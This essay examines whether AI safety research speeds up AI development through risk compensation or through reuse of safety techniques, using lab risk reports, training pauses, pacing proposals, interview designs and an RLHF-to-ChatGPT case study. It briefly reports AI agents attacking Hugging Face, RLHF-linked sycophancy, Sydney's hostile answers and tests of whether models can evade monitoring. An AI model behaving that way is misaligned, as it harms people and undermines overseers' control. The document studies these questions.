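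Anthropic covers the decision to proceed very briefly in its report. It concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. The examples it gives elsewhere in the report include making safety practices cheap enough for other labs to copy and informing governments about AI. It adds that this argument may carry more weight if the risks rise. A company that weighs risk against benefit has no fixed limit on risk, since it could accept more danger from a model it expects to do more good.

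The report also acknowledges that Anthropic may be speeding up its competitors. Competitors can train their own systems on the outputs of Anthropic's models, work out its methods by studying those models, or benefit from the investment that its success attracts. The report lists safety research among the benefits instead, counting the wide use of Anthropic's alignment methods as an achievement. Its discussion of acceleration does not consider whether any of those methods also made models more capable, which is the question that technique reuse raises.

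The report argues that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for experience with the older model to be informative. According to a footnote, Anthropic removed some of this content to protect its intellectual property. The redacted text might have contained evidence of reuse, since a comparison of how Anthropic built two successive models would provide much the same information as a training-configuration history.

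The February report had no earlier decisions to review, but Anthropic wrote that future reports would generally cover its decisions to continue or stop developing and deploying more capable models. The July version of the policy, published shortly before the August 2026 Risk Report, is narrower. It requires a review of changes to safeguards and of decisions to use certain models internally between reports. A report could meet that requirement without explaining why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April or why it judged Fable ready in June.

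### Delays that companies disclosed

Anthropic's most recent delay left a better record. In November 2026 the company announced that it had postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports a delay of at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the actual one in January.

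The same post cites an earlier document, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a new base model for more than a month to protect it from theft. It also warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the sceptical author believes there was some delay. Both disclosures come from Anthropic, so they are not independent, but the company had less reason to show off its caution to investors than to the public.

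The delay is good evidence that safety was holding back training. Evidence of risk compensation would have to come from what happens next. If the January start depends on specific security work in Anthropic's internal plan, and the start moves whenever that work runs early or late, then the security work determines when training starts. If new chips were always due in January, the security work may not be what determines the date.

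OpenAI's pauses are harder to follow. The company disclosed one in August, but *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published in November, dates a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models to September. Its largest training run had restarted by then, so these were probably separate pauses. An internal log of which runs stopped, who stopped them and what had to happen before each could resume would show whether they were. The conditions for resuming would be especially useful because they would show which safety improvements allowed the company to pursue more capability.

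### A public rule linking capability to safeguards

The November essay by Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman also proposes a rule that would make those conditions public. Labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Perplexity would be one measure of capability. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that monitorability and alignment would limit progress "in the immediate term".

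A rule like this would produce three dates for each lab: when its models reached the limit, when its safeguards met the condition, and when it went past the limit. Suppose Alder's models improve steadily until they reach the limit in March, stay there until its monitoring passes the test in August, and improve again from September. The five-month plateau would be strong evidence that the limit held Alder back and that better monitoring allowed it to continue. If Alder's models were still well below the limit in August, the monitoring did not free it to build anything.

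The proposal is still far from this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rule. OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because OpenAI measured them on its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that labs could game the measure, though less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

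Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that pretraining loss, which expresses the same thing as perplexity, doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning later in training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. Lower loss means better prediction, and a higher index score means a more capable model.

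| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

This weakness matters especially for technique reuse. Alder's answer checker works during reinforcement learning, so it would leave pretraining loss unchanged. Alder could stay at its limit for five months and reuse a safety method to build a model that is much better at programming, while the line on the public chart stayed flat. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push labs towards reinforcement learning in any case. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the labs.

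### Who can see the records

Some outside evaluators now work inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each work there within an agreed scope. These evaluators are best placed to see risk estimates and safeguard tests, but their access may not extend to the meetings where executives choose a launch date.

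Much can remain private even when outside evaluators study a lab. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's first results on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers.

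Redactions made for that reason would hide more evidence of technique reuse than of risk compensation. A safety method that improved Anthropic's models could help a competitor, whereas a manager's reason for accepting a risk usually would not. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access might not show which of the two had occurred.

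Auditors may see more. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, and it is too early to know whether auditors will examine the reasons for launches or only check that each lab followed its procedures. Anthropic's own policy provides for a yearly outside review of procedure only.

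Regulators already receive some information. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that a European code of practice calls for similar documents. A new plan from California's governor would go further and put every major AI company under continuing independent oversight. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature has yet to take up these recommendations.

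Courts can force a company to hand over documents that it would not publish. According to Wiblin, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its agents' attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Records of what OpenAI's managers knew before the attacks, and what they required before training resumed, would be direct evidence of whether safety concerns actually limited what the company did.

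*Musk v. OpenAI* is a less promising source. Elon Musk's lawsuit is about whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose, so the evidence centres on the company's structure, money and leadership. The best-known emails date from 2015 to 2018, years before OpenAI had a safety framework. Testimony about a later launch could still be useful, but lawyers would have asked about it to support a different argument.

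### Records written to justify a decision

A risk assessment may come after the decision it appears to explain. If Alder's managers had already promised customers a 20 March launch when the safety team wrote its assessment on 15 March, the team may have cited the classifier as the reason for a release that would have happened anyway. The final document would look the same if the managers had waited for the team's conclusion.

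At Anthropic, staff draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Williams and Freund describe the company as "grading its own homework". But the policy also requires staff to criticise the draft, and their comments go to the board with the report. Those comments would be more informative than the published version, because they could show that the analysis originally supported not going ahead.

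Researchers could also check how often a lab's launch assessments end in refusal. Suppose Alder has written 20 assessments and approved every launch. If the assessments guided its decisions and one model in ten was too dangerous to release, the chance of 20 approvals would be about 12 percent. If Alder wrote them to justify decisions it had already made, 20 approvals would be almost certain, so the record would favour this second explanation by a likelihood ratio of about 8.

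The calculation would be unfair to Alder if its managers dropped dangerous models before anyone wrote a formal assessment. Only records of rejected options would show that, and a lab has little reason to keep careful records of products it never launched. Lawsuits may make these records even less complete, since managers who expect a court to read their emails may decide the hardest questions in conversation instead of in writing.

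## What can interviews with developers establish?

Managers can describe in interviews how they settled hard questions in conversations that nobody recorded. Interviewers can also ask what they would have done if a safety result had failed, which few documents record. But memory is less reliable than a dated record, and people at AI labs have reasons to slant their answers. What interviews can establish also depends heavily on whom a researcher asks and in what order.

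### Who knows what

Engineers are better witnesses to technique reuse, while managers are better witnesses to risk compensation. An engineer on Alder's training team knows that the answer checker scored practice answers in the last training run, and roughly how much it helped, but may never have heard that managers refused to release the model because of the pathogen risk. The managers know why they refused, but may think of the checker purely as a safety tool.

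Even managers differ in what they know about a deployment decision. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's leadership makes the final decision on each deployment after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Members of the group know which risks they raised, but only the leadership knows whether those risks changed the decision.

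A head of research might know both the training recipe and the reasons for a delay. But a lab has very few such people, so a study that relied on them would have a tiny sample. They would also have a lot at stake, because outsiders can easily identify them and they are personally responsible for the outcome.

Engineers are also becoming less able to explain how the work was done, because AI agents now do much of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If an agent at Alder tries the checker in training, finds that it helps and adds it to the recipe, perhaps no engineer will remember why, and the researcher would need the agent's logs. People such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make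 the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, so for now this problem mainly affects testimony about technique reuse.

### Building the study around one decision

Asking lab staff about one launch or one pause can produce facts that someone else can check, while asking them whether safety research speeds up AI will mostly produce opinions.

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's choice not to follow are good candidates for interviews. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. If so, better safeguards may have let Anthropic keep working when it would otherwise have stopped. Its managers could say whether they ever considered stopping. The study should also include decisions where a safety result changed nothing, because launches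 that labs already credit to safety work are a biased sample.

Each interview starts with the timeline, and the interviewer does not mention safety research. At Alder, the first questions would be when the manager originally expected the new model to launch, what was preventing the launch on 10 February, and what had changed by 4 March. A manager who brings up the classifier unprompted provides better evidence than one who agrees when the interviewer suggests it. Suppose the probability of an unprompted mention is 0.5 if the classifier brought the launch forward and 0.1 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 5. If the interviewer asks whether the classifier made the launch possible, the probability of a "yes" might be 0.9 if it brought the launch forward and 0.6 if it did not, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

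After going through the timeline, the interviewer asks what would have happened without the safety result. A general question such as "Would you have launched without the classifier?" invites a statement of principle, so the interviewer should ask about a particular meeting: "Suppose the classifier had failed its last test on 1 March. What would you have proposed on 4 March?" The interviewer should then ask what Alder would have tried next and how long it would have taken, since if it could not launch in March, Alder might have sold to vetted laboratories in April rather than waited five months.

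The researcher interviews people separately and asks them not to discuss the questions until everyone has answered. If two managers independently name the same obstacle, their agreement is much more convincing than if they had been telling the story together for a year. The researcher then checks each account against dated documents, such as model reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulations require these reports to include the reasons for deployment.

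The table gives sample questions for Alder, with answers that would favour each route.

| Question | Whom to ask | Answer favouring risk compensation | Answer favouring technique reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had to happen in February before the model could launch? | Managers | "We needed a way to block pathogen requests." | "Its coding had to improve, and the checker fixed that." |
| What would you have proposed if the classifier had failed? | Managers | "Keep selling the old model." | "Launch anyway. The classifier wasn't what we were waiting for." |
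| What changed in the training recipe, and who suggested it? | Engineers | "More data and more chips. Nothing came from the safety team." | "We started scoring practice answers with the safety team's checker." |
| What would you do if outsiders showed that the checker missed rare, dangerous faults? | Both | "Pull the coding agent until we had something better." | "Keep training with it. It still catches ordinary bugs." |
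| Did anyone propose putting the classifier on the old model and stopping there? | Managers | "Yes, but with the classifier we could afford to release the new one." | "That wouldn't have helped. We needed a better coder." |

Only the last question covers offsetting. A manager who says that Alder "could afford" the new model is describing a choice to give up part of the safety gain. Some answers in the right-hand column, such as "launch anyway", are stronger evidence against risk compensation than for technique reuse, so the researcher still needs an engineer to confirm that the method helped.

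### An experiment with a hypothetical launch

A researcher can run an equivalent of the four-group vaccine trial using hypothetical launches, though no lab would run one on a real launch. Each participant reads about a launch at an imaginary lab and says how many months the lab should wait. The descriptions differ only in how much a new safety result lowers the estimated risk and how much its method improves the model.

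*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) offers a template, although its subjects are AI models. Each model plays someone responsible for a deployment and is told how many points it will gain if the launch succeeds and lose if it fails. A delay scores zero. The model is also given the chance that a safety report contains problems and how serious past problems have been. It then chooses whether to inspect the report before going ahead. A researcher interviewing lab staff would ask about the launch date instead of the inspection.

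Suppose Alder's staff give these average answers:

| | Method does not improve the model | Method improves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk stays at 9 in 1,000 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Estimated risk falls to 2 in 1,000 | 4 months | 2 months |

In the first column, lower risk alone brings the launch forward by four months. In the top row, a better model alone makes no difference, because danger is holding the launch back. Once the risk has fallen, the better model saves two more months. On average, lower risk saves five months and the better model saves one, but these averages hide the better model's dependence on lower risk. Trammell's model, extended to include technique reuse, predicts this pattern for a lab below its ceiling.

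Staff at a lab already at its ceiling might answer "three months" in both cells of the left column and "one month" in both cells of the right column. At that lab, lower risk would make no difference, and the better method would save two months.

The researcher could measure offsetting with an extra question. Participants would see Alder's risk estimates for both models, with and without the classifier, and say which model they would sell with the classifier. Those who choose the new model would give up a third of the safety gain.

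The experiment has two limits even if everyone answers honestly. First, the description has to state how much the method improves the model, so the answers can show how people respond to a better model but not whether the method produces one. Only training with and without the method can show that. Second, it needs a large sample. If answers vary with a standard deviation of four months, the formula for comparing release dates requires 63 people in each group, or 126 in all, to detect a two-month effect, and about 500 in all to detect a one-month effect. A lab has that many engineers, but only a handful of people decide on releases, and an engineer who has never sat on a release committee would be guessing what it would do.

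Stated choices may also differ from real ones. Developers can say they would delay a hypothetical launch without facing pressure from investors or a rival's new release, and everyone at a lab knows which answer sounds responsible. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 percent of salary, but some people named more than their whole estimated wage, and METR considered the evidence weak. It suggested making the choice real by taking away some participants' tools for a month.

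A researcher can get closer to a real decision by asking managers before they make it. In late February, before the classifier's final test, each of Alder's managers could privately write down what they would recommend if it passed and if it failed. They would have a reason to think carefully, because they would soon have to vote under one of those outcomes. Their recommendation for the other outcome would record the counterfactual before they knew the result.

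### What existing interviews and surveys cover

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI in 2024, was an early report on a closely related subject. It is based on interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 AI safety experts, who were chosen for variety, seniority and availability. The interviewer asked which research would most reduce existential risk and whether it could backfire, often rephrasing the second part as whether it could speed up AI capabilities. Participants commonly objected to this way of thinking on the grounds that all useful safety research can in principle help capabilities.

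One participant, Ajeya Cotra, compared AI developers to drivers in a fog, with spikes on the ground, a cliff ahead and piles of gold along the way. She would clear the fog even though the cars would then go faster. The drivers might speed up because they felt safer, or because they could steer better towards the gold. The interview question did not distinguish between these reasons, so a "yes" could reflect either one. The listed questions did not cover particular releases, and the author found that people interpreted the same question differently.

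For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had left one. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered deployment, but the reported answers are forecasts about future models rather than accounts of past launches. All eleven current and former lab employees were research scientists, so they were better placed to discuss methods than release decisions.

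Interviewees' forecasts are still useful for studying why a lab delays a model's release. When Field and colleagues asked why labs might keep powerful models to themselves, competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews, limited computing power in 10, and concern about security and the spread of capabilities in only 6. An interviewer should therefore ask about commercial reasons for holding a model back before accepting a safety explanation.

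Anthropic has shown that a lab can question its own staff on a larger scale. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews about how they used Claude, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This was a counterfactual estimate, but about a tool rather than a launch. METR's survey, conducted from February to April 2026, was also about the value of AI tools.

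AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at six frontier labs. According to AIWI, the survey covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, channels for disclosure and how labs evaluate the concerns raised. Answers on the last topic could provide evidence about releases, but AIWI has not yet published results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the companies answered questions about which safeguards they require for models used internally. Their answers are official positions rather than individuals' accounts of decisions.

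None of these studies reports whether a particular safety result changed a particular release. The closest testimony comes from journalism. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. OpenAI confirmed that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

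This is good evidence that safety concerns were holding back releases in November 2026, which risk compensation requires. It is weaker evidence about what the companies would do after a safety advance. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, in which case the companies might release the models whether or not safeguards improved. And the people familiar with the debate may not be the ones who will decide it.

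Journalists and campaigners tend to hear from people who are worried. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former lab employees about the dangers of superintelligence. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. A study of model releases that used the same sample would collect much about safeguards and little about training recipes.

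### Memory, credit and loyalty

People are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, even in their own recent work. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that 16 software developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just finished the tasks. A manager recalling a launch from a year ago has a harder job, and also knows how the launch went. If nothing bad happened, the manager may remember the risk as smaller than it seemed at the time and conclude that Alder would have gone ahead without the classifier, whereas after an attack the same manager may remember insisting on the classifier.

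METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey, possibly because they knew about the earlier error. Telling managers how badly people judge such questions might make them more careful, but it might just lower their answers. METR also asked about the same gain in several ways, and the answers did not quite match. An interviewer could likewise ask how many months the classifier saved and, later, when the launch would have happened without it.

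Safety researchers have a motive to believe that their work was decisive. Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania. If others feel the same way, those who stay are disproportionately people who believe that safety work matters. METR's survey suggests how inaccurate people's beliefs about their own work can be. Of seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable, METR could inspect the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

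The bias affects some answers more than others. We expect safety staff to exaggerate how often safeguards permit releases and to play down offsetting. "Our classifier made the launch possible" flatters them, while "Alder used up a third of our safety gain on a stronger model" suggests that their work helped put a more dangerous model on the market. An engineer on the training team would instead be tempted to take credit for an improvement that came from the safety team.

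Money and loyalty may keep current employees quiet. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt risky. Asked why, 42 percent feared an industry blacklist and 40 percent feared losing shares in their company. A marketing agency ran the survey, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if silence is at all common, meeting minutes will understate disagreement, and a confidential interview may be the only way to find it. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported a related fear among staff that they would lose influence over decisions if they spoke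 out.

Former employees can speak more freely, but some left angry and some now campaign against their old employers. Of six named whistleblowers whose later careers AIWI followed, three founded organisations active in AI accountability, and one won in court but still cannot find work. Witnesses with a grievance can still be right. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, one colleague wrote in a private chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Loyalty and resentment bias accounts in opposite directions, so when a current manager and an embittered former one give the same reason for a delay, neither motive explains their agreement.

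Confidentiality agreements limit what developers can say in interviews. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* notes that OpenAI published its policy only after public pressure over clauses that barred former staff from criticising the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers, and cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former lab employees asked for a right to warn about advanced AI. Such protections are meant for people who expose misconduct or danger, and an engineer who explains why a lab added a checker to its training recipe is probably doing neither. Interviews, like redacted reports, are therefore likely to leave out more about technique reuse than about risk compensation.

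Anonymity helps less here than in a general survey. AIWI lets people withhold even their employer's name, but researchers studying Alder's March launch have to know that their witnesses were at Alder in March. If five people attended the meeting, any detailed quotation will identify its source to the other four. Checking that participants are genuine is also in tension with protecting their anonymity. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet lists metadata on how people complete the survey among its checks for impostors. Researchers could publish only what at least two witnesses independently confirmed, but that would exclude uncorroborated testimony from the one person who saw both the training recipe and the vote.

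Coventry's ethics board approved AIWI's survey, but many groups that might run a release study have no ethics board. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the lack of formal ethics review at companies and non-profits makes research with human participants harder, especially when the risks are high. These groups could get ethics review through a university partner and gain access to a lab through outside evaluators already working there. The lab would still have to let its managers explain a launch to someone who might conclude that the launch made the world less safe.

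## Why does public evidence rarely separate the two routes?

Even a manager who talks freely about a launch may not know which route sped it up, because one piece of safety research can make a model both more useful and easier to trust. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF began as safety research and helped produce ChatGPT. People have cited it as an example of both routes.

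### From a safety project to ChatGPT

For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a rule that rewards it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each option a score and converts the scores into a probability:

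probability that a person prefers A to B = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, while the robot learns by trial and error to do whatever scores well.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The post describes the method, which OpenAI's safety team developed with DeepMind's, as a step towards safe AI. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* also treats it as technical AI safety research. But safety was not its only stated purpose, since the 2017 paper noted that handling vague goals could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

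Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

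- People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.
- They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.
- On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent.
- The reinforcement learning stage needed less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

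The new training initially made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data reversed most of the decline.

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for developers who build on its technology. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods (OpenAI, 2022). MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

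### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

OpenAI's managers may have released a free chatbot to the public only because RLHF had made it less likely to insult people or invent facts. If the release then offset some of that safety gain, it was risk compensation of the kind Trammell suggested. Alternatively, RLHF may have turned an awkward text predictor into a product that people wanted, which brought in money and customers regardless of how dangerous anyone thought it was.

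Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that neither effect was large. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would by then have had good reasons to develop it. He also argued that any delay from withholding it would have been partly temporary, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed.

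He also doubted that a world without RLHF would have been more cautious. A company that ran into visible problems would have adopted RLHF then, or patched the problems another way.

Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

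Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT alone had added the equivalent of about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to access and designed for conversation.

Habryka and Christiano later moved closer together. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 percent, enough to bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. Christiano guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16.

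These estimates cover every way in which ChatGPT sped up AI. They don't separate the weeks gained because OpenAI dared to release a chatbot from those gained because the chatbot was better. Christiano and Habryka could therefore have agreed on the exact number of weeks without knowing which route produced them.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile answers in early 2023, and people disagreed about whether it showed that RLHF lacked good substitutes. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next-best method did not produce a commercially viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Another participant pointed out that Sydney also searched the web, which gave users new ways to manipulate it.

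The other chatbot was Sparrow, which DeepMind had trained on human feedback and introduced shortly before ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Sparrow suggests that someone else would have built a similar product. But DeepMind had helped develop RLHF, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger effort to apply it to language models, had moved to DeepMind. Sparrow therefore doesn't meet Habryka's request for examples from labs without such connections.

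RLHF has since become a normal part of product development. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* credits it with making models easier to use. Labs have also added reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how soon others would have adopted RLHF if safety researchers had not gone first. The spread of RLHF does not settle that dispute, because Christiano expected it too.

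### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The citations are unusually clear in this case. Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the method they use, and Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both papers. OpenAI used a safety method directly to make a product more useful, but the citations cannot show why it felt ready to launch ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues also say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as earlier work by other researchers, so some of the credit may belong outside safety research.

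The InstructGPT experiment is also well controlled, because the models share an architecture and differ only in their training on human data. That training made GPT-3 more useful, which supports technique reuse, and less likely to make things up, which would have reassured a cautious manager and so fits risk compensation. Adding or removing the whole method changes both properties at once, so the experiment cannot separate the two routes. OpenAI says the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, so the result is better evidence of greater usefulness than of greater capability.

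The size of the safety gain is harder to state because it depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it had no advantage, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much worse than GPT-3, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. Without an overall figure, nobody can say what share of the gain the release of ChatGPT offset.

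The experiment also bears on Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. People preferred InstructGPT in about 73 percent of comparisons with a model that had only imitated sample answers. This favours Habryka, although the figure measures how often people preferred InstructGPT, not how strongly.

OpenAI also used a better form of imitation. It trained a later model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the model-written answers that reviewers had rated highest, then used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. Some people who used both agreed, while another found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. The newer model may have included other improvements. The older one had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison partly depends on what counts as RLHF.

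One participant suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely by its bad answers. If so, RLHF's most important effect is also the hardest to classify, because a chatbot that rarely insults its users is both safer and easier to sell. A manager who refuses to launch a rude chatbot may be worried about harm, the company's reputation, or both.

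The dates fit either route. ChatGPT came out ten months after InstructGPT became the default for developers, which is equally unsurprising whether RLHF had reassured OpenAI or improved the product. OpenAI had sold developers access to GPT-3 before InstructGPT existed, and had offered models from the stronger GPT-3.5 series without full RLHF since about March 2022, so it was not keeping such models from everyone until RLHF made them safe. But a free public chatbot is a much wider release, and OpenAI may have wanted more assurance for it. Anthropic had also trained an assistant with human feedback before ChatGPT came out and kept it for research, so having the method was not enough to make every lab launch.

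Later doubts about RLHF offer a weak version of the refutation test. Researchers have linked training on human feedback to sycophancy. *On Dwarkesh’s Podcast with OpenAI’s John Schulman* notes that Leike, while head of alignment at OpenAI, made clear that such techniques should not be expected to work on more capable future systems. Labs kept using RLHF, as technique reuse predicts, but these doubts did not remove the reassurance that mattered in 2022, which was that RLHF made toxic and invented answers less common.

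OpenAI's launch post is the closest thing to a public record of the decision. It lists the reduction in harmful and untruthful outputs from RLHF among the safety measures for the release. Like a citation in a system card, this is weak evidence, because a company would probably mention the benefit even if the launch had not depended on it. Ouyang and colleagues had also given a commercial reason to invest in RLHF, which helped OpenAI's customers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Neither document records whether managers had ever refused to launch a chatbot without RLHF.

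Testimony does not settle the matter either. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, so his testimony is useful on the method's origins but weak on the launch. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT according to Patel's *John Schulman*, would be a better witness to the launch. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about what Schulman would have done without the earlier safety work. Christiano thought Schulman would have built something just as good, because he wanted to make useful things. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI.

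Habryka also recalled that Christiano had once thought RLHF unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, but conceded that he might be misremembering.

### An effect that does not divide

Statisticians use mediation analysis to divide an effect between the paths that produced it. Kosuke Imai, a political scientist and statistician, and his co-authors have shown that even a randomised experiment cannot do this without further assumptions, some of which cannot be checked against the data, and this limit applies to ordinary vaccine trials.

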